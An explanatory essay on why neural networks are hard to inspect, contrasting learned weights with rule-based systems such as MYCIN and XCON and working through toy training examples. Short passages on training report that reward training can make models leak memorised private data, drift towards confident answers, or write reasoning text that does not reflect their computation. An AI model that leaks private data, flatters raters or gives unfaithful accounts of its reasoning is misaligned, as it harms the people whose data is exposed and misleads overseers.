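# How generative neural networks process patterns, and why their reasoning is hard to inspect

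## Written rules and learned weights: the background

Generative neural networks are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of examples and use those patterns to produce new text, images or other data. The language models behind today's chatbots are the best-known kind. Their developers can print out every number in a model, but can only partly explain what the numbers mean or why the model gave one answer rather than another. Much of earlier artificial intelligence used rules that people had written, so people could explain a program's conclusion by looking up the rules it had applied.

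### One task, done two ways

Suppose a shop wants a program that finds complaints among its customers' messages. A programmer might start with one rule: if a message contains "late", "broken" or "faulty", label it a complaint. This rule labels "The parcel was late" a complaint, but not "Thanks for everything". The program is a rule-based system, which means its knowledge is a list of if-then rules. Rule-based systems are a type of symbolic system. Symbolic systems reason by applying explicit rules to symbols, which are marks whose meaning people fixed in advance. Here, the programmer decided that the label "complaint" stands for complaints.

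The rule misclassifies some messages. "The kettle lasted two whole days" is a complaint but has none of the three words, while "Are you open late on Fridays?" has one of them and is only a question. The programmer can add exceptions to the rule, and then exceptions to those exceptions. Browning and LeCun describe the same problem across the whole field in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. Rules for logic and mathematics were simple enough to program, but turning human expertise into rules was so slow and expensive that the problem became known as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

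A neural network can do the shop's job without containing any rule about complaints. It consists of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers, with each layer's results feeding the next. While the network processes a message, each neuron has a number called its activation. Each connection between two neurons also has a number, called its weight. Smolensky (1988) explains in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that one neuron's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection. The receiving neuron adds up these influences and then alters the total in a fixed way, for instance by replacing a negative total with zero.

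A toy version is small enough to work through by hand. Its input layer registers only three words, "late", "refund" and "thanks", each with an activation of 1 if the word is in the message and 0 if it isn't. Two neurons, A and B, sit between the input and the final score. The numbers are invented for the illustration:

A = 0.8 × late − 0.3 × refund + 0.7 × thanks − 0.8

B = 0.9 × late + 0.6 × refund − 0.5 × thanks

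score = 1.2 × A + 1.0 × B − 0.7

If A or B comes out negative, it becomes zero. A score above zero means "complaint".

| Message | A | B | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel was late | 0 | 0.9 | 0.20 | complaint |
| How do I claim a refund? | 0 | 0.6 | −0.10 | not a complaint |
| Thanks for the refund | 0 | 0.1 | −0.60 | not a complaint |
| Thanks for the late delivery | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.54 | complaint |

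The sarcastic message gets the highest score of the four, though the network contains no rule about sarcasm. In a real network, no person would have picked the numbers either. The programmer collects messages that people have already labelled, starts from arbitrary weights, and runs a procedure that adjusts the weights slightly towards values that would have given better scores. The labels specify the correct output for each message, but not what A and B should do along the way. Smolensky pointed out that training examples never specify the values of any such "hidden" neurons, because these neurons represent neither the input nor the output.

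The shop's network produces a single score. A generative model is built from the same kinds of parts, but it has vastly more of them and is trained to produce new data like its examples. A model trained on text could write the complaint as well as spot it. It reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word.

### Following a rule and processing a pattern

A rule's condition either holds or doesn't, but in the toy network a word's effect depends on the other words in the message. Adding "thanks" to a message about a refund lowers the score by half a point, while adding it to a message about lateness raises the score by about a third of a point.

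Processing a pattern here means responding to a new input according to how it resembles earlier ones across many small features at once. Browning and LeCun give the example of chairs. Nobody can give a definition that covers all chairs, but training can bring images of chairs close together in the network's internal space, and a new object then counts as a chair if it lands near them. Symbols have no such built-in distances, so the symbol for "chair" is no closer to the symbol for "stool" than to the one for "Tuesday" unless someone writes a rule connecting chairs to stools.

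One advantage of rules is that one person can tell them to another. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence and a lifelong advocate of building it on logic, made this point in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a draft commentary on Smolensky's article. His example was NETtalk, a network that learned to turn written English into speech by adjusting 20,000 weights. An English speaker who hears that the letter Q in Chinese names stands for a "ch" sound can immediately read the names aloud correctly. McCarthy argued that surely nobody does this by instantly adjusting thousands of connections in the brain. NETtalk had no way to be told such a rule. Today's language models do, since they can act on a fact supplied in the message while their weights stay the same.

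A network's behaviour may fit a rule even if the rule isn't stored anywhere inside it. Smolensky expected this to be common, because many soft numerical influences, settling together, can produce behaviour that a hard rule describes at least most of the time. Someone who inspects a network and writes down such a rule has described its behaviour, but may have learned little about what produced it.

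### Opacity

Each part of the shop's rule-based program means something because a person gave it a meaning. The network's parts acquire their roles in training, and nobody writes the roles down. The usual word for the result is opacity. As a working definition, a system is opaque when every number in it is available but the meaning of the numbers is not, so that people can observe its workings and still can't say why it behaves as it does. (Philosophers draw finer distinctions.)

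The toy network is small enough to inspect by hand. Its three input words allow only eight combinations, and trying them all shows that A becomes active only when "late" and "thanks" occur together. A responds as strongly to the sincere message "Thanks for staying open late" as to a sarcastic one, and the network would file that message as a complaint. The obvious label for A, "sarcasm neuron", is therefore wrong, but it takes a well-chosen example to show this. A large language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens and billions of weights, and nobody can try all the combinations.

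Some companies keep their weights private, but the networks' reasoning would still be hard to inspect if they published them. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly argues that learning remains opaque even with full access to the learning mechanism, so something other than limited access must be responsible.

Spreading knowledge over many numbers does not by itself make a network hard to inspect. McCarthy (1988), in *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)*, imagined an ordinary computer running a symbolic program from a holographic memory, which spreads every item across the whole store. No single spot in the memory would correspond to any instruction, yet the machine could still fetch each instruction by its address. McCarthy concluded that "mere lack of localization doesn't amount to much". This seems right, and it narrows the problem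 to how the stored contents can be read. People designed the holographic computer's addressing, so its contents can be read back, but training spreads knowledge across a network's weights without providing a way to read it.

The phrase "the meaning is not available" does not rule out researchers working out part of a key afterwards. *Weight Oracles* (2026) says that research from 2020 onwards has established that weights are structured stores of learned behaviour. In one study it cites, researchers predicted how well trained networks perform using only statistics of their weights, without running the networks on any data, and the fit was close to perfect (an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 would be exact). This is still far from knowing why a network flagged one particular message, but it does mean that opacity comes in degrees.

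### The dispute over symbols

For a long time many researchers assumed that an intelligent machine would have to be a symbolic system. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave this assumption its classic form in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They defined a physical symbol system as a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns, and processes that combine the symbols into expressions and copy, change or destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. They hypothesised that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

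Newell and Simon proposed that symbol systems are sufficient and necessary for general intelligence, and called this an empirical hypothesis that could be false. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system so that it showed general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. If symbol systems are necessary, anyone who analyses a sufficiently capable network for long enough ought to find symbols in it, which would help people inspect its reasoning.

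They also said in the lecture that programs are not black boxes, because they are artifacts that people have designed, and "we can open them up and look inside". When a theorem-proving program failed, a researcher could find the flaw by running it a few times and looking at the code. Their reason applies only partly to a trained network, because people design its layers and training procedure but not its weights.

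Networks had been out of favour for some years when, in the 1980s, a training method called backpropagation made it practical to adjust their hidden layers. The approach to the mind built on such networks, called connectionism, grew fast. Smolensky, a supporter, wrote that in about five years it had gone from "an obscure cult" to a movement that made scientific meetings look like "connectionist pep rallies".

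The most influential objection came in 1988 from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity. It is expected if thoughts have parts, as sentences do, because the second thought reuses the parts of the first in a different order. But one can wire a network to represent both thoughts or only one, and the basic theory of networks is "absolutely indifferent" between the options, in a phrase of Fodor and McLaughlin's that *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could run a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits run a program, but they thought that the symbols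 would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the machinery that runs them.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa found a weakness in the argument. A symbolic machine can have the words "John", "loves" and "Mary" in its alphabet and still run a program that never produces "Mary loves John". Recombinable parts make systematicity possible but don't guarantee it, so the symbolic side, too, needs a further assumption. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* says this deepens the challenge, because neither side can now claim that its architecture alone guarantees systematicity.

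Smolensky replied that the symbolic camp had put the explanation at the wrong level. In the networks Smolensky had in mind, a concept is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many such patterns. One model of English verbs represented the word "go" as a large pattern over minute features of sound, such as roundedness "preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". People don't think about verbs in those terms. Smolensky's central hypothesis was that a complete, formal and precise account of such a system exists only at the level of individual neurons. People can still describe the system in terms of familiar concepts, but the description will be incomplete, informal or approximate. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that Smolensky's fine-grained features still represent things in the world, so the theory only divides representations more finely.

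The exchange was about human minds, but Smolensky's hypothesis also implies that any explanation of an artificial network that is short and familiar enough for a person to follow will be inexact. In the article, Smolensky set out to formulate the view rather than argue for it, and he put any substantial test at least a decade away.

Neural networks went on to succeed without such a test. In 2012 networks trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of images, easily beat all competing methods at recognising pictures, and within a decade language models such as GPT-3 were learning from text that nobody had labelled by hand. Opinion remains split on whether networks have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's original challenge. Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, judges it met or nearly met, pointing to a training technique that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2023 and that Smolensky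 himself called a breakthrough. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argue that it has not been met. Success at tasks can't settle this by itself, because a network might succeed with or without forming something like symbols internally, and finding out which requires looking inside it.

### McCarthy's warning

McCarthy predicted this situation, though retellings have exaggerated his prediction. In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, an essay for Communications of the ACM, Walid Saba reports that McCarthy said on several occasions that networks or evolutionary methods might produce some kind of AI, but that even its designers would not understand how it worked. Saba cites McCarthy's *From Here to Human-Level AI*, which is mostly about what logic-based programs would need to handle common sense.

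McCarthy put this most clearly in the slides for a lecture on 23 March 2004. If the logical approach reaches human-level AI, McCarthy (2004) wrote, people will have come to understand how to represent the information that is available for achieving goals. A learning or evolutionary system "might achieve the human-level performance without the understanding". This claim is milder than Saba's version and slightly different. McCarthy feared that people would miss a general theory of how to represent knowledge, while Saba's version concerns the workings of a particular machine. Someone could trace one output through a network without having that general theory.

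The warning is easiest to understand alongside a remark McCarthy (2007) made three years later in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, that the abilities of computer programs correspond to the mechanisms that their designers "understand well enough to put in programs". That is a fair description of a rule-based system, where someone has to know a thing before the program can use it, but learning removes that requirement. Saba also argues that a system that can't explain its results can't generalise or plan either, but language models now do both, even though their builders are still working out how.

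## How a rule-based system reasons and explains itself

MYCIN needed much more explanation than a rule that flags messages containing "late" or "broken". Researchers at Stanford University began developing it in 1972 to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections, often before a laboratory had identified the bacterium. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Its developers expected doctors to reject advice that came without reasons, so they made the program record its reasoning and print parts of that record on request.

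Shortliffe gives a typical rule in *Details of the Consultation System*. If an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family of bacteria that includes E. coli.

### From the goal back to the facts

MYCIN conducted each consultation by trying to apply one rule, the "goal rule". In outline, the rule was that if the patient has an organism requiring treatment, the program should list the drugs that might work and choose the best. At the start the program had no data about the patient, so it could not determine whether the condition held. It looked for rules that could establish this and found one under which an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease. Five more rules helped determine whether an organism was significant. Under one of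 them, an organism was probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood. No rule could determine where a sample had come from, so the program printed a question and the doctor typed the answer.

This procedure is called backward chaining. The program starts from a possible conclusion and works back through the rules that could establish it until it reaches facts it can look up or request.

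Two routines did the work in MYCIN. MONITOR went through a rule's conditions one at a time. Whenever a value was missing, FINDOUT tried to get it, either from the doctor or by handing MONITOR further rules to try. For laboratory results, FINDOUT went to the doctor first. For things that a doctor would also have to infer, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried the rules first. MONITOR dropped a rule as soon as one condition failed, so the doctor never saw the questions that the rest of the rule would have raised. Nearly every question on the screen was there because one particular rule needed the answer. (The exceptions were some basic questions that the developers moved to the beginning, because doctors found it annoying when these didn't come first.)

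Few rules in medicine are certain, so MYCIN did not stop at the first rule that succeeded. It tried every rule that bore on a question and combined their support. Each conclusion had a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to 1 (proved). If one rule supported a conclusion at a and another supported it at b, and both numbers were positive, the combined factor was

a + b(1 − a)

Suppose the two rules give 0.7 and 0.4. The first falls 0.3 short of certainty, and the second adds four tenths of that 0.3, or 0.12, for a total of 0.82. Taking the rules in the other order gives the same total, 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.82. The total never goes above 1, however many rules agree.

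The numbers in this formula depended on the patient as well as the rule. Suppose MYCIN's confidence was 1.0 in the Gram stain, 0.8 in the rod shape and 0.6 in the aerobic growth. It took the smallest, 0.6, as its confidence that all the rule's conditions held, and multiplied it by the rule's own certainty factor of 0.8. The result, 0.48, was the rule's support for Enterobacteriaceae.

An inspector could follow every step of this arithmetic and still miss a flaw in it. The formula gives 0.82 even if both rules rest on the same laboratory finding, so that the second adds little or no evidence. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later described the method's theoretical and practical limitations and favoured belief networks, which use ordinary probability theory to handle uncertainty.

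### WHY and HOW

As MYCIN worked, it built a trace that its developers called the history tree. Each node in the tree represented a goal, such as identifying an organism. The node recorded the number of any question the program had asked the doctor, the rules it had tried, and whether each rule had succeeded. If a rule had failed, the tree also recorded the condition that caused the failure.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a session in which a doctor reaches question 15, which asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and displays rule 37. Three of the rule's conditions are already established, and the question concerns the fourth. The doctor types WHY again, and the program moves one level up the tree,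 explaining that rule 3 uses the category to determine the organism's identity.

A HOW question goes down the tree instead. The doctor asks how the program established one of the three conditions, that the organism is facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the program names rule 27, which supported this at 0.8. The doctor then asks how it established that the organism is Gram-negative. The program answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

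Because the tree also recorded failures, a doctor could find out after the session why the program had not used a piece of information. The reply might name a rule that could have used the information and the condition that kept the rule from applying. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* traces these features to a debugging command Shortliffe added, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then had the rules translated into English, and Randall Davis built WHY, HOW and the tree on top. *Knowledge Representation Issues*, a textbook section, still teaches "how" and "why" questions as ways of moving through a proof.

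### Was the advice any good?

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, reports a test of the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN prescribed treatment from written summaries of the cases, as did five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated every prescription without knowing who had written it or that one of the ten prescribers was a computer program.

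| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases accepted by most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

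MYCIN got the highest score, 65%, but the best of the faculty specialists was only two ratings behind, at 62.5%. With ten cases, it is fair to conclude only that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists did. Its score also sounds worse than it was, because the evaluators disagreed among themselves. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight evaluators, while the other four wanted a second drug as well.

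The evaluators rated only the prescriptions, so the study did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone. But in a later survey, 200 physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a program of this kind.

### Why people could inspect it

Every symbol in MYCIN had a meaning before the program ran. The developers built the rules from about 60 basic elements and wrote an English phrase with blanks for each one. If a doctor contributed a new rule made of the same elements, the program could print it in English immediately. Nobody had to study the running program to learn what a symbol meant, whereas this is necessary for neuron A in the toy network.

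MYCIN's reasoning also came in separate steps. It treated any condition with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less as false, and a rule with a false condition contributed nothing. An inspector could therefore list the rules that had led to a conclusion and ignore the others. Certainty factors, like a network's activations, are numbers that the program multiplies and adds, and the toy network also has a cut-off, at zero. But MYCIN applied its cut-off to statements such as "the organism is a rod", which a doctor could check.

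The trace was part of the computation. Whenever a rule's conclusion took effect, MYCIN stored the details with that rule, and the HOW command later displayed the rule that had run. Nothing in a language model's design guarantees that its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, is a record of the computation behind that answer, though it can look like one. MYCIN's guarantee was also limited, because its explanation routines did not read the code that decided when to try each rule. Programmers had built their own understanding of that code into the routines, so anyone who changed how the rules ran would have had to update the explanations to match.

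MYCIN originally used rules for diagnosis but chose drugs with ordinary LISP code. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* says that the explanation system could not, at that time, justify a choice of drug the way it justified a diagnosis. People had written both parts, so human authorship alone did not make the program explainable. Clancey later reworked the drug selection so that an algorithm proposed treatments and rules evaluated them, and the program could then explain its choices.

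### What the rules left out

MYCIN's rules came from experts and the program could print them in English, so they seemed like good teaching material, and Clancey built a second program, GUIDON, to teach them to medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) calls it "completely surprising" how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule did not include this reason, and MYCIN could apply it correctly without it. A doctor who typed WHY would see the rule and the goal it served, but not the medical reason behind it. Clancey points out that experts can break a rule in unusual cases because they can reason about its justification. For example, a doctor might accept stained teeth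 if no other drug would save the child, but MYCIN could not weigh that trade-off. The rule had bothered Clancey for years, and in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) he recalls writing an essay in April 1975 on why it was so difficult to understand.

The order of a rule's conditions could also have a reason that the rule didn't state. One rule checks whether the patient is over 17 before checking whether the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition spares the doctor a pointless question about a child, but nothing in the rule distinguishes it from the medical conditions. Other orderings were arbitrary, because MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order. It might raise alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543.

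Some rules were harder to follow than the thinking behind them. Rule 500 interprets the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid using five numerical ranges, each with its own certainty factors for different types of meningitis. Clancey graphed the rule and found a simple pattern, which an expert put in a sentence: below 40, think of a virus, and above 100, think of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis.

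Clancey supplied some of the missing reasons by writing a program that linked each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. For the rule connecting alcoholism with one type of meningitis, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and leaves the patient more open to infection. This is an improvement, but a listener can still ask "why" about each new reason. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon involves chemical bonding, and where to stop depends on what the listener already knows. A trace can therefore record every rule a program applied without including the reasons for trusting those rules.

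### Getting knowledge out of experts

When Clancey's team asked, physicians very often couldn't justify the rules they believed and followed either, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not recalling steps they had consciously taken.

The developers had met the same difficulty when they collected the rules. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, asking the experts to tell them everything they knew was "totally useless". They succeeded by discussing particular difficult patients, pressing the experts to justify each question and decision, and writing down one inference at a time. The experts could then read and criticise the rules. This work became known as knowledge engineering, a term that *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum.

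Experts also know when to use a particular piece of knowledge. For example, certain skin lesions suggest infection with the bacterium Pseudomonas, which is easy to write as a rule. But one expert explained that he would tend to ask about the lesions only if he already suspected Pseudomonas. To capture this, the developers had to allow a new kind of rule, with the organism's identity in both the condition and the conclusion, and make the program try such rules only after all the others. When a network learns from examples instead, its developers don't have these conversations, in which an expert might have noticed a bad rule.

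### Upkeep

XCON, originally called R1, was a rule-based program whose rules multiplied and kept changing. It worked out how to assemble computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American manufacturer. In *R1*, McDermott (1981) describes how the program took a customer's order, added or substituted parts to make it complete, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. The company's factories had used it regularly since January 1980.

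*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and the company designed a new rule language, RIME, to rewrite it in. According to Wright (1993), the most serious drawback to emerge once the program was in use was the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid.

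Each rule in such a system may be readable, but the feature that makes rules easy to add also hides how they affect one another. Someone adding a rule to MYCIN did not have to say how it related to the existing ones, because FINDOUT would pick it up whenever it was relevant. Nobody therefore wrote those relations down, and anyone who wants to change a rule later has to work them out. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, add that developers usually don't specify clearly what each rule is for, which makes it hard to understand and modify.

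Shortliffe gives an example of how rules interact, in which four rules form a circle. A helps to establish B, B helps to establish C, C helps to establish D, and D helps to establish A. MYCIN avoided an endless loop by skipping any rule that needed a fact it was already in the process of establishing. Which of the four rules it skipped depended on the fact it was first asked to establish, so reading the rules one by one would not show this. A trace would show it for only one run, but an engineer about to change one of XCON's rules needed to know how the rules would interact on every future order.

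### Proofs too long to read

Some mathematical proofs have no missing reasons and don't rely on interviews with experts, but people still can't follow them because they contain too much reasoning. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that this is impossible in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016). *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) reports that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825.

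One can write the problem in pure logic. Each number gets a statement that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple gives two requirements, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is blue. A program called a SAT solver looks for a way to meet all the requirements at once. Heule and colleagues used one that split the search into a great many cases and showed that each ends in a contradiction. This took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. At one character per byte, a person reading a million characters a day would need more than half a million years to read it.

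The proof has all the features that made MYCIN inspectable: its symbols have fixed meanings, its steps are discrete, and the record contains the reasoning itself. But people have to leave the checking to another program, much as researchers now pair proof checkers with neural networks. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), researchers rebuilt the proof as a million cases and ran them through a formally verified checker, which took 2,608 days of computing. The check establishes the theorem provided that the translation into logic is correct. A person can read the translation, since it repeats the same two requirements for every triple. But the million cases give no short explanation of why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number.

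## How training turns examples into weights nobody wrote

MYCIN's developers got its rules from experts one inference at a time, but the developers of a language model write no rules about language. They collect a very large amount of text and start a network with arbitrary weights. A program then repeatedly has the network assign a probability to every possible next token in the text, and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable.

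Even the tokens need not mean anything. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a common program that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

### One update, worked by hand

Suppose the text so far is "The parcel arrived" and the network has a vocabulary of only three tokens: "today", "late" and "blue". Its last layer gives each token a score, which can be any number. Here the scores are 2, 1 and 0.

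A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and divides each result by the total, 11.107. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

In the training text the next token is "late". The program measures the network's error with a number called the loss:

loss = −log(probability of the correct token)

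With natural logarithms, −log 0.245 is 1.41. The loss would be zero if the network had given "late" a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Next the program computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as each score rises. The loss equals the logarithm of the softmax total, minus the correct token's score. Raising any score increases the logarithm at a rate equal to that token's probability. The correct token's gradient is its probability minus 1, because the loss formula subtracts its score. The gradient is therefore 0.665 for "today", 0.245 − 1 = −0.755 for "late", and 0.090 for "blue". To reduce the loss, the program moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. With a step size of 1, it subtracts the gradient from the scores.

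| Token | Score | Probability | Gradient | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| today | 2 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 1.335 | 0.36 |
| late (correct) | 1 | 0.245 | −0.755 | 1.755 | 0.55 |
| blue | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.09 |

The probability of "late" more than doubles, and the loss falls from 1.41 to 0.60. "Today" was a good guess too, but it loses almost half its probability because this text continued with "late". Other texts will raise it again. Over many examples, these changes tend to balance out when each token's probability matches how often it follows similar wording.

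### From the scores back to the weights

The program can't actually set the scores, because the network computes them from its weights. It has to change the weights instead.

Each score is a sum of activations, each multiplied by a weight. If a neuron in the layer below has an activation of 0.5, a slight increase in its weight to "late" raises the score for "late" by half as much. The gradient for that weight is therefore 0.5 × (−0.755), or about −0.38. Because this is negative, the program increases the weight. The neuron's weights to "today" and "blue" have positive gradients, so the program reduces them.

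To correct the earlier layers, the program also needs a gradient for the neuron's activation. If its weights to the three scores are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4, the gradient is

1.0 × 0.665 + 0.2 × (−0.755) − 0.4 × 0.090 = 0.478

This is positive, so the loss would have been lower if the neuron had been less active. The program adjusts the weights leading into the neuron accordingly, then repeats the calculation for each earlier layer until it reaches the first, a procedure called backpropagation. If the cut-off at zero has set a neuron's output to zero, no correction passes back through that neuron. In the toy complaints network, neuron A outputs zero for "How do I claim a refund?", so training on that message would leave A's weights unchanged.

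Real updates are much smaller and combine many examples. In one set of runs in *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), each update used 196,608 tokens, so ten billion tokens took about 51,000 updates. The step size (the learning rate) never exceeded 0.0004. A trained weight is the sum of many tiny corrections, most of them averaged over unrelated texts. Nobody had a reason for the final value of a particular weight, whereas a rule in MYCIN usually had a medical reason behind it.

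### The scale of current models

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six open models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. It uses about 23 billion parameters for each token, because most layers contain 192 blocks of neurons, called experts, and a learned routing step selects eight of them per token. One further block processes every token. The model's vocabulary has 250,624 tokens, so softmax takes that many scores as input rather than three.

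Pre-training, the main stage of next-token prediction, used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material. A second stage applied the same objective to about 1.9 trillion more, which the team had selected more carefully. Other open models are larger. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 552 billion parameters in the main network and 45 trillion training tokens, which include images. Moonshot AI calls its Kimi K3 the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters on its product website, Kimi (2026). The model uses 104 billion of them on each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

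The K2-Horizon team published the weights, the pre-training data, the training logs, the code and 68 versions of the largest model saved at successive stages of training. With enough computing power, someone could rerun the training and record each update. The record would show how every weight reached its value, but it would be far longer than the 200-terabyte proof about coloured numbers, and it would not show what any weight does.

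Some weights are made by combining several versions of a network. At the end of pre-training, the team averaged the weights of the last few saved versions. Later it trained five specialist models, for tasks such as search and scientific reasoning, and merged their weights into one model. The merge took a few minutes and kept most of what each specialist had gained.

### Training on preferences and rewards

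Pre-training produces a model that continues text, which is different from answering a question well. Developers usually train it further on example conversations, using the same next-token loss, and then on judgements of its answers.

Keller and Eisenmann describe how human raters label a model's outputs by how well they match the behaviour the developers want. Further training then makes the model produce the preferred kind of response more consistently. Each rating applies to the whole response and doesn't show which part the rater liked. If raters tend to favour long or confident answers, the model will drift towards them, even if nobody asked for either quality.

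For questions with checkable answers, a program can do the rating. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) had a model make 16 attempts at each question. An attempt received a reward of 1 if it contained the correct answer, 0.1 if it didn't, and 0 if it was empty. If four of the 16 attempts are correct and none is empty, the average reward is 0.325, so each correct attempt is 0.675 above the average and each wrong one is 0.225 below it. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. The corrections still reach the weights by backpropagation, but the examples now come from the model instead of existing text.

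When training rewards only correct final answers, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and a useless step in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Training can also change behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. In one paper, rewarding correct answers about harmless facts made models leak more of the private data they had memorised.

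### Training keeps whatever predicts

The formulas for the gradient contain activations, weights and probabilities, but no term for whether a person would recognise a pattern or approve of it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that, for an image classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is "no more natural" than any other equally predictive feature.

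Even people who know a network's training objective, data and design can't reliably predict what it will learn. In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) describes a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. When the researchers examined how the network worked, they found that it added numbers by turning them into rotations around a circle, using trigonometric identities that nobody had taught it. They could identify the method only because they already knew the mathematics.

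### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient one weight and adds up the results. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

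Another program in the project learned if-then rules from patient records. No expert had written these rules, but people could read them. One was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would deny asthmatic patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

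The researchers inferred that the networks must have learned this pattern too, since it was in the data, but they did not find it inside the networks. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers rejected the networks as too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

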